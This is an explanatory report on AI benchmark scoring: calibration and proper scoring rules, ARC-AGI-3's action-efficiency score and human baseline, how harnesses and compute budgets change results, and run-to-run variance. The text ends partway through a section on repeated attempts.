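A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Accuracy is only the share of correct answers. In the invented example below, three systems each answer 12 of 20 questions correctly:

- System C states 90% confidence in every answer.
- System D states 90% confidence in ten answers, nine of them correct, and 30% in the other ten, three of them correct.
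- System E states 60% confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Average points per question at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 60% | 30 points | 0.33 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| System D | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | −0.47 | 0.30 |
| System E | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.67 | 0 |

The last column assumes that each system answers only when its confidence is above 75%. System C answers every question and is penalized for eight errors. System D gives only its ten confident answers, and System E never answers.

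Calibration error in this report means expected calibration error. To calculate it, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Systems D and E both have an error of zero, but only D's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust. Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, because a system can get a perfect score by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. It also doesn't measure hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues note, a system that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

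A good Brier score doesn't prove good calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a forecaster can score well by separating likely events from unlikely ones while still being overconfident. Someone who has to weigh a probability against the consequences of a decision needs that probability to be right, so evaluators should publish a calibration measure alongside the Brier score.

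### Confidence in current tests

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, with a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got only 70.5% right but scored almost the same, 0.105, by judging better when to be confident. One volunteer can't stand for people in general.

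Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, asks models to state a confidence with each answer. It uses a variant of calibration error that squares the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test's leaderboard, reports that the first models tested had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. By autumn 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%.

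Much of that fall could have happened without any improvement in self-knowledge. A system that always claims to be certain has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so its error shrinks as its accuracy grows. At 54.8% accuracy, such a system would have an error of about 45%. The entries in second and third place have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. Either system would have an error of about 54% if it always claimed to be certain, so the third-placed system's stated confidence was hardly better calibrated than that. The leaderboard ranks by accuracy, so the rankings don't reflect this difference.

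*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers directly. It contains 6,000 factual questions and instructs models to answer only if confident. Its index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8, so a system that never answered would have come fourth with a score of 0. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% against 36%), but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, so its index was roughly −10.

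A system can also raise its score on this index just by knowing more. The blog Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy in April 2026 and that, on nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Those figures imply an index of around 20, far above the 2025 leader's, although the model was no better at abstaining than GPT-5.

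Proper scoring rules suit forecasting tests well because forecasters already give probabilities and events eventually settle the question. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses the Brier score, under which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists results from ForecastBench's first year: 0.096 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), 0.121 for the general public, and 0.122 for the best language model when it could see a crowd's forecast. Without the crowd's forecast, the best model scored 0.136. These results are for models from 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones. Tests also use different versions of the Brier score. *Forecast-Dojo* adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so an even forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

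### Tasks without a clear probability or outcome

All these rules depend on the stated probability being meaningful. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that a probability a model states on request may partly reflect the wording of the prompt instead of the model's underlying uncertainty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* found that, on a set of hard mathematics problems, leading models' accuracy hardly varied with their stated confidence, except for OpenAI's models.

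These scores also depend on the grader marking answers correctly, and penalties increase the effect of grading mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer that fails an exact match may be valid but missing from the answer key. Such a mistake lowers the system's score by 1 point under ordinary marking, but by 4 points with a threshold of 0.75, because the system loses the point it should have earned and also receives a penalty of 3.

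Longer work seldom has a single outcome that can be given a probability. A biography may contain fifty claims, two of them false. Kalai and colleagues can count the whole text as an error, but they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. They also acknowledge that people express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. An agent that repairs software could state how likely its change is to succeed, but the right probability depends on whether unit tests or the software's maintainers judge the change. In METR's study of AI-written changes, an agent whose confidence matched the unit-test results would have been badly overconfident about whether the maintainers would accept its work.

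## Scoring efficiency against a human baseline

Most scoring rules give the same marks for a success no matter how many unnecessary moves the system made. The ARC-AGI-3 rule also counts the moves. This approach comes from an argument that François Chollet made in 2019, before he co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation and designed its tests.

### Why Chollet measures learning instead of skill

We can reasonably infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they must have learned the game using abilities that would also help them learn other things. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that this inference fails for machines, because a developer can give a machine skill through built-in knowledge, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or through training data.

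Chollet illustrates the use of training data with a hypothetical program that plays a video game from a lookup table. The table stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations, and in a new situation the program plays the move stored for the most similar one. With enough entries it will play well, though it has almost no ability to deal with anything unfamiliar. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

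Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill therefore takes account of what the skill cost. Each task in some chosen range contributes, roughly:

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions, weighted by how much each task matters. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution the system starts with. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge or the behaviour that worked in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, and both start with 0.2 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 0.3 units of experience and the other 0.8, their denominators (prior knowledge plus experience) are 0.5 and 1.0, so the first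 system's contribution is twice as large.

The formal version measures these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. No general method can find that length, so an evaluator can't calculate the formula for a real system. For practical comparisons between people and machines, Chollet recommends choosing tasks that both can learn, fixing a level of skill, making sure both start with similar knowledge, and comparing how much experience each needs to reach that level.

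### From the definition to the games

ARC-AGI-3 follows this approach fairly closely. The fixed level of skill is completing a game level, and the number of actions is a proxy for experience. To keep prior knowledge similar, the designers rely on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as expecting objects to persist and some things to act with a purpose. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also compare the games with one another. Two games are probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

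Each game has at least six levels, which the player must complete in order. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. A player who presses keys at random can sometimes get through a tutorial. *ARC-AGI-3* calculates a 1 in 355 chance of this happening on the first level of ls20, one of the public games.

The number of actions is an imperfect measure of experience in Chollet's sense, because every action counts equally, whether it reveals the aim of the game, reveals nothing new, or carries out a plan the player already understands. Comparing the number with a human baseline partly corrects for this, because people also need actions to carry out their plans.

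### How the score is calculated

The foundation calls its scoring rule Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. The first step is to count the actions that affect the game, leaving out any reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model.

For each level that the system completes, the foundation divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result:

level score = (baseline actions / system's actions)²

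A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level the system doesn't complete scores zero. If it uses fewer actions than the baseline, it can score above 100% for the level, up to a cap of 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because later levels require a fuller understanding of the game. Leaving a game unfinished limits its score. A system that completes the first four of five levels can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%, however fast it was. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

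The example below uses an invented game with five levels and a baseline of 10 actions on each. The system completes four of them.

| Level | Weight | System's actions | Baseline / actions | Level score (squared) | Weight × level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | – | 0 | 0 |
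| Total | 15 | | | | 4.75 |

The game score is 4.75/15, or 31.7%. Without squaring, it would be 6/15, or 40%. The system completed 80% of the levels. The 66.7% limit does not affect the score, because the system was too slow on levels 2 and 4 to reach it.

The foundation's documents give two different caps on a level's score. The formula in the paper limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of 1.3225. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The lower figure seems to be in use, since *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes an agent built for these games, reports that 62% of the levels the agent completed earned "the maximal score cap of 115%".

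The difference affects how much a fast player can make up for a slow level. Suppose a system gets the maximum on the first four levels of the invented game. With a cap of 1.15, it can take up to 11 actions on the last level and still score 100% for the game. With a cap of 1.3225, it can take up to 16. Under either cap, a system can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes 100% as matching it on every level.

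### The people behind the baseline

The foundation recruited several hundred members of the public (458 or 486; its documents differ) for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Participants had one attempt at each game and no instructions. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, from which the foundation selected 135. It left out sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, abandoning hard ones to look for easier ones.

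The foundation sets each level's baseline at the upper median number of actions among the people who completed it. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest number of actions. The rule was stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and the cap was 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

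ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and a wrong guess made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. With a very fast player as the baseline, that bad luck could dominate the level score. If the second-best person took 10 actions, the median person 15 and the AI 20, the AI's level score is 25% under the old baseline and 56% under the new one. The foundation raised the cap because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

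The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for people and AI alike, which is small on a 100-point scale but large relative to the leading models' scores, all below 1% at the time. The models' ranking also changed. In The Decoder's launch figures, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.37%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.26%). In the April version of the paper, Opus is first with 0.5%. The two changes can't fully explain the new figures, because a slower baseline and a higher cap cannot lower a score, yet GPT-5.4's fell to 0.2%.

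The baseline is still based only on people who succeeded. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished, so the baseline for the last level, which has the largest weight, is based on their results alone. When just two people complete a level, the upper median is the slower of the two.

### How the average tester did

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes all or even most of them. In ARC Prize's table for the public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

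In a March 2026 discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* on the forum Hacker News, a commenter called Imnimo suggested that a more useful number would be the score of a system that replayed the moves of a randomly chosen tester in each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports nearly the same measure, estimating from the published records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

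The estimate is plausible, although OpenAI had an interest in the answer because it was arguing that the foundation's harness underrated its model. A tester who gives up on a game loses the marks for its most valuable levels, and the squaring and the cap reduce the average further. For example, a person who needs 5 actions on one level and 20 on the next, both with a baseline of 10, scores 115% and 25%. These scores average 70% before weighting, even though the person was twice as efficient as the baseline on the first level and half as efficient on the second.

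The 48% probably understates what the testers could have done with more persistence. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed, and the $5 bonus gave people a reason to drop a hard game and try another. The bonus also rewarded finishing a game regardless of how many actions it took. The models had no reason to save actions either because, as OpenAI points out, nobody tells them how they will be scored.

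A system that scores 50% on the public games is therefore doing about as well as the average tester, not half as well. The estimate doesn't carry over directly to the official leaderboard, which uses unpublished games that are harder for both people and AI. The average tester probably scored lower on those games.

### Objections to the rule

Many critics object to the squaring. momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that it penalizes below-human performance "for no reason" and makes the score informative mainly when a system is close to human level. The arithmetic supports the second point. Improving from five times the baseline to three times raises a system's score on a level by seven percentage points (from 4% to 11%), while improving from one and a half times the baseline to the baseline raises it by 56 (from 44% to 100%). Steady improvement can therefore look like stagnation followed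 by a sudden jump, as with the ten-step task earlier in this report.

The foundation replies that an unsquared ratio is too lenient on wasted actions, because a player who took twice as many actions as a person would get half marks. Squaring the ratio gives slow solutions some credit but brute force almost none. On Hacker News, Chollet added that the formula was "pretty standard" and was inspired by Success weighted by Path Length, a measure of how well robots navigate. But that measure uses the unsquared ratio of the shortest path to the path taken, so it is a precedent for scoring efficiency but not for squaring the ratio.

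Another Hacker News commenter, famouswaffles, complained that the score combines how much a system can solve with how efficiently it solves it, so a system that scores 5% could be solving almost nothing or solving everything slowly. A system would indeed score 5% if it completed every level of every game with about 4.5 times the baseline number of actions. A system that matched the baseline on the first level of each six-level game and never got further would score almost the same (1/21, or 4.8%).

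The same mixture appeared in a 2025 contest that the foundation held with an early version of the games and the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists one entry that completed 13 levels in 109,108 actions and scored 6.71%, and another that completed only 5 levels, in 11,890 actions, and scored 8.04%. Whether the second entry was better depends on what the reader wants to know. An evaluator can remove the ambiguity by publishing the number of levels completed next to the score.

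Critics have also objected to the rule that stops a system after five times the human number of actions. The foundation calls the rule's effect on scores negligible. This is true for the level where the system is stopped, because a system that slow could earn at most 4% of that level's marks. But the rule also denies marks on later levels to a system that would eventually have understood the game and played those levels well.

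Most criticism of the baseline concerned its original, stricter form, which used the second-best player. Chollet defended that standard as "very achievable" and well short of perfect play, before the foundation switched to the median. The change doesn't answer momom2's other complaint, that the baseline is noisy. With only a few players per level, it may be close to the best possible play in one game and far from it in another. Squaring makes the noise worse. If different testers had set a baseline of 12 actions instead of 10, a system that took 20 actions would score 36% on the level instead of 25%.

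The last main objection is that the rule does not count the computation a system does between actions, which can include reasoning for hours or writing a program that simulates the game and searches for the best sequence of moves. Some commenters on Hacker News saw no reason to count actions if a machine gets the same result in less time. Others replied that actions have consequences outside a game. One said they would prefer a surgeon who removes a tumour in one operation to a machine that needs ten.

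The foundation acknowledges in its paper that it made an "opinionated decision" to measure cost only in actions. It argues that the number of actions shows how much contact with an unfamiliar environment a system needed, which computing cost can't show. This agrees with Chollet's 2019 definition, which mentions computation, time and energy as costs that others might want to add. The official leaderboard also lists the price of each run beside its score. ARC Prize paid $18,817, or about $342 per game, for the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, while its human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

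The definition also divides by prior knowledge, which the score accounts for less well. The foundation limits what the games require a player to know, but it doesn't measure what a system already knows. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need fewer actions, and its higher score would look like faster learning. The foundation believes leading models had such practice on its two earlier tests.

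### When a system needs fewer actions than people

With its highest reasoning setting and the memory features OpenAI had built for it, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation's staff had expected AI to remain less efficient than people in its use of actions. They thought that even a system that could finish a game might need many more actions to explore it.

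ARC Prize now says that leading models mostly either fail to work out how a game functions or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* found a similar pattern in its agent, which completed 143 of the 183 public levels. On the levels it completed, its median number of actions was 77% of the baseline, and it matched or beat the baseline on 66%. These results are weaker evidence than Astra's, because the public games are easier and open to anyone who builds an agent.

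If most levels end in either failure or a nearly full score, efficiency scoring does little to separate the best systems, and their results depend mainly on which levels they complete. The agent completed 78% of the levels but scored only 59.4% overall. About a third of the levels it completed took more actions than the baseline, and the levels it did not complete reduced its score disproportionately if they came late in their games, where levels carry more weight.

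The cap also hides how far ahead of people a system is. A system that uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline reaches the maximum level score of 115%, and one that uses half as many gets the same score. momom2 had complained about this in advance, and the complaint matters more now that the best system is far beyond the cap on an average level. ARC Prize separately published a comparison of raw action counts, which is more informative about Astra than the score is.

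### Other ways to compare a system with people

Researchers who train AI on ordinary video games have long used a human-normalised score. It sets random play at 0% and a human player at 100%:

normalised score = (system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

If random play earns 50 points, a person earns 250 and the system earns 450, the normalised score is 400/200, or 200%. The formula works for any game that keeps points, and subtracting the random score removes credit for luck. But it compares final skill and ignores how much practice each side had, so it rewards skill that Chollet says a developer can produce with more practice. The formula also has no cap, so a system that scores 2,000% on one game and 10% on each of nine others averages 209%, despite playing far worse than a person on those nine. The cap in ARC-AGI-3 prevents this, but it also hides large advantages.

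A percentile gives the share of people whom the system outperforms. Unlike a single baseline, it shows how unusual a result would be for a person. Burnell and colleagues' large, representative sample of adults would make it possible to calculate one. A system that matches the baseline throughout both r11l and bp35 scores 100% on each, even though finishing r11l only puts it level with all ten people who tried it and finishing bp35 puts it in the top seventh.

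The foundation's human data are too limited for reliable percentiles. With ten players per game, each person shifts the result by ten points. The testers were also paid volunteers in one city, and the foundation didn't select them to match the wider population. A larger sample would fix both problems, but it would cost more and expose the unpublished games to many more people. Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that beat everyone in the sample. A system that uses slightly fewer actions than the best player and one that uses half as many would both outperform 100% of the sample.

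## How software, tools and budget change a score

The people who set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline could remember what they had worked out on earlier moves, but a language model keeps no memory between requests. Its only information about the game so far is the text that the harness sends it, so a poor harness can stop a capable model from learning.

### What happens between two moves

The harness has to find an action in the model's reply. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the model can name an action in ordinary text or give it in a structured format, with coordinates for a click. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness requests another. The harness then passes the action to the game, receives the new grid and saves a record of the step. It builds the next request from the instructions, the history and the new grid.

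The history soon becomes too long to send in full. Each grid has 4,096 cells, and the harness ARC Prize was using in July 2026 dropped the oldest messages once the total passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within that limit. A model on a late level often couldn't see the early levels, which introduce the rules that later levels combine.

The harness also discarded the model's private reasoning, the long working-out that current models write before they reply, but kept its past moves and the short notes in its replies. Suppose the model makes three clicks and infers, in its private reasoning, that clicking a red cell rotates a shape. On the fourth move, it has the clicks and the resulting grids but not that inference, so it has to work out the rule again and may get it wrong.

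OpenAI's software addresses both problems. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history. Compaction replaces old messages with a summary when the history gets too long. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses them in its products.

### The July dispute

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had official scores of 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the 25 public ones. The low scores puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI observed that the model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

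The right comparison for the 38.3% is the 13.3%, since both scores come from the public games. ARC Prize's documents conflict on whether the public or semi-private set is harder. The paper that introduced the games calls the semi-private set much harder for people and AI. In its testing policy, ARC Prize calls the public set harder and expects lower scores on it. Sol's two official scores fit the paper's claim, but one model's results are not enough to show which set is harder.

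ARC Prize had earlier studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize found three kinds of reasoning error behind these scores. OpenAI saw similar confusion in Sol and blamed much of it on the harness. An evaluator who reads the record of an attempt may mistake a model that has lost its earlier conclusions for one that reasons badly. Reasoning errors may still account for much of the remaining shortfall, because Sol scored far below 100% even with both settings on.

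According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether that setup used an older OpenAI interface with fewer features.

### Harnesses built for the games

ARC Prize also kept its harness minimal because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games, and the score then partly measures that knowledge. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and tested them on the full public set, most of which the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

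*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such a harness doesn't transfer to unseen games, but these two results support a weaker claim. The harness helped on tr87, which was not one of the three games its designers had targeted. One failure, on bp35, doesn't show that such harnesses usually fail on unseen games.

Later harnesses did well on almost the whole public set. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks its predictions against what happens, and plans using the program. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games where it had earlier scored 13.3% and 38.3%.

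That figure probably overstates the harness's general value. The games were public, so the designers could study them while building the harness. They also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game with a score below 80%, and kept the better result. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, contrasts its 99.95% for Anthropic's Opus 5 with the 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private games, so the two numbers almost certainly come from different games.

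Tools change both what a test measures and how well the system does. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let the model write and run code. For tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, model the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

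A much smaller model can also do well with enough engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's Kaggle competition that used a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The system saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code in files, so they were still available when its context filled up. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices, and some of the training used records of the agent's own attempts. ARC Prize's official leaderboard tries to exclude this kind of preparation aimed at a single test.

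### Two scores for the same model

In September, ARC Prize began publishing two results for each model when both were available, one from a standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

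News reports widely compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the two scores are from different tests. The like-for-like figures are 7.8% and 62.7%, a very large gain in two months.

Constantin's headline goes too far, though. Sol had both memory features in OpenAI's July test but scored only 38.3% on the public games. The features seem to have let Astra use an ability that Sol mostly lacked.

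Autumn results show the same gap for other developers' models. The standard-harness scores for the last three models below come from Faisal's report of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 points |
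| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |

The 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. It is almost certainly an adapter score, because the scores listed for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are adapter scores. The list also gives 99.09% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

The harness also affects the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter. That two-point gap is little more than the credit for one of the 55 games, so the adapter scores hardly distinguish the two models.

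### Which harness gives the right score

ARC Prize compares a model taking its standard test to a person walking into its testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no external tools. It expects a future AGI to solve the games under those conditions, without software made for the task. A buyer choosing between models from several developers also benefits from a common interface, because no developer can gain an advantage by tuning it.

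OpenAI argues that nobody uses its models the way the standard harness runs them. A model trained to keep its plans in private reasoning will write short notes, so it loses the plans when the harness discards that reasoning. Burnell and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, also favour testing whole systems, because the model is hard to separate from the rest of the system.

ARC Prize partly accepts this last point. Its paper notes that a model may already use tools behind the developer's interface, where the foundation can't see them. ARC Prize also expects the best general ideas from harnesses to move into models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first elicited through prompts and OpenAI later built into o1.

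The comparison with people also supports using the adapter. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they could keep their train of thought from one move to the next, which the standard harness prevents a model from doing. The standard harness may still usefully measure how well a model decides what to write down for later. But the penalty ranges from 17 to 48 points in the table, so the same conditions disadvantage some models more than others.

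The adapter score is therefore better evidence of what a deployed product can do. The standard score is better for comparing developers, provided readers remember that it partly reflects skill at note-taking. ARC Prize sensibly publishes both, and the difference between them is also informative.

Even a standard harness can change. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 1.5% and linked to a new default prompt, which explicitly told the model it could carry information forward. The scores from the March launch came from the original five-sentence instruction, which did not mention this. The prompt change probably explains little of the later rise to 62.7%, but nobody can be sure without rerunning the old models.

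### A score is one point on a curve

Most systems do better with more computation, up to a point, so systems ranked at one budget might be ranked differently at another. Suppose system F scores 40% at $1 per task and gains ten points each time the budget doubles, while system G scores 55% at $1 and gains four points per doubling. G leads by 63% to 60% at $4 per task, but F leads by 70% to 67% at $8.

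A December 2024 test of a preview of OpenAI's o3 led ARC Prize to treat cost as part of the result. The test used ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's original set of static puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks when the system produced six samples per task, and 87.5% when it produced 1,024 samples and used about 172 times the computation. Computation doubled more than seven times, and each doubling added about 1.6 points on average.

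ARC Prize now puts the cost of o3 at $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. It could pay a person about $5 per task. It has recalculated the o3 costs twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models, although o3's answers never changed. Token counts are a steadier record of how much computing a model did, though prices still matter to buyers.

ARC Prize now requires a measure of efficiency with every score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost, with a line connecting each model's results at different reasoning settings. These lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games look quite different.

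| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the maximum setting gave the highest score at the lowest cost. A likely reason is that a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves, and ARC Prize pays for a request with every move. More reasoning therefore doesn't always cost more, so an evaluator who wants to compare systems at equal cost has to measure the cost of each run.

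The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With no reasoning, the adapter scored 34 points higher than the standard harness did at maximum reasoning, and it cost $2,641 less. On the combinations of game and setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. The adapter's best result came at the high setting, but its lead of 1.3 points over the maximum setting is less than the credit for one game. The score was lower at the low setting (17.5%) than with no reasoning (35.2%). That gap is harder to attribute to chance, and its cause is unclear.

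All 12 runs also exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy, with the cheapest costing $17,332. If ARC Prize had stopped each run at the limit, Astra's scores could have been much lower, because missing outputs count as incorrect under the leaderboard's rules. ARC Prize had announced a hard limit per game after Opus 4.8 also went over $10,000. The rule that stops a system after five times the human number of actions applies regardless of how much the system has spent.

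Competitions can control the budget more directly by fixing the hardware and the time. Frieder's system had nine hours on one graphics card, with no internet access. Such limits don't depend on prices, but they exclude the largest models, so the results are weak evidence of what a developer with a data centre could achieve.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a score only if the evaluator reports the conditions of the run. ARC Prize has published most of these conditions for GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%.

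| What to state | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% |
|---|---|
| Model and reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra, high |
| Tasks | 55 semi-private games |
| Harness and memory | Provider adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction |
| Tools | No code execution or web search by default |
| Limits | Five times the median human number of actions on a level |
| Cost | $18,817 at retail prices |
| Number of runs | One at this setting |
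| Selection | The best of six settings |
| Who ran the test | ARC Prize |

The selection row is easy to leave out. Publishing the highest score from six settings tends to overstate what a single new run would produce. ARC Prize published all six scores, and the other five ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%.

An evaluator should also publish the prompt and the form in which the system receives the task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats both as part of the test. If one agent gets ARC-AGI-3 screens as images and another gets only text, or if one has an extra command, the two agents have taken different tests, even though the games are the same. The report should also state how many tokens the system used, how the evaluator counted unfinished tasks, and whether anyone had trained the model or designed the harness with this test in mind.

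Short summaries usually omit most of these details. ARC Prize's list of results shows 30.16% for Opus 5 in July and 97.72% for Fable 5.2 in November, in the same column. The July score predates the provider adapter, so the score to compare it with is Fable 5.2's 81.2% on the standard harness.

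## Repeated attempts, reliability and error bars

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra once at each reasoning setting, so nobody knows how much its scores would change in a second run. When evaluators do repeat attempts, the results often differ a lot. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work with business software, several models tried the same expense-claim task three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on the first attempt and 0.10 on the third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 and 0.70. A comparison based on a single attempt could therefore have put either model far ahead.

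### Why the same system passes and fails

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request always produces the same text.

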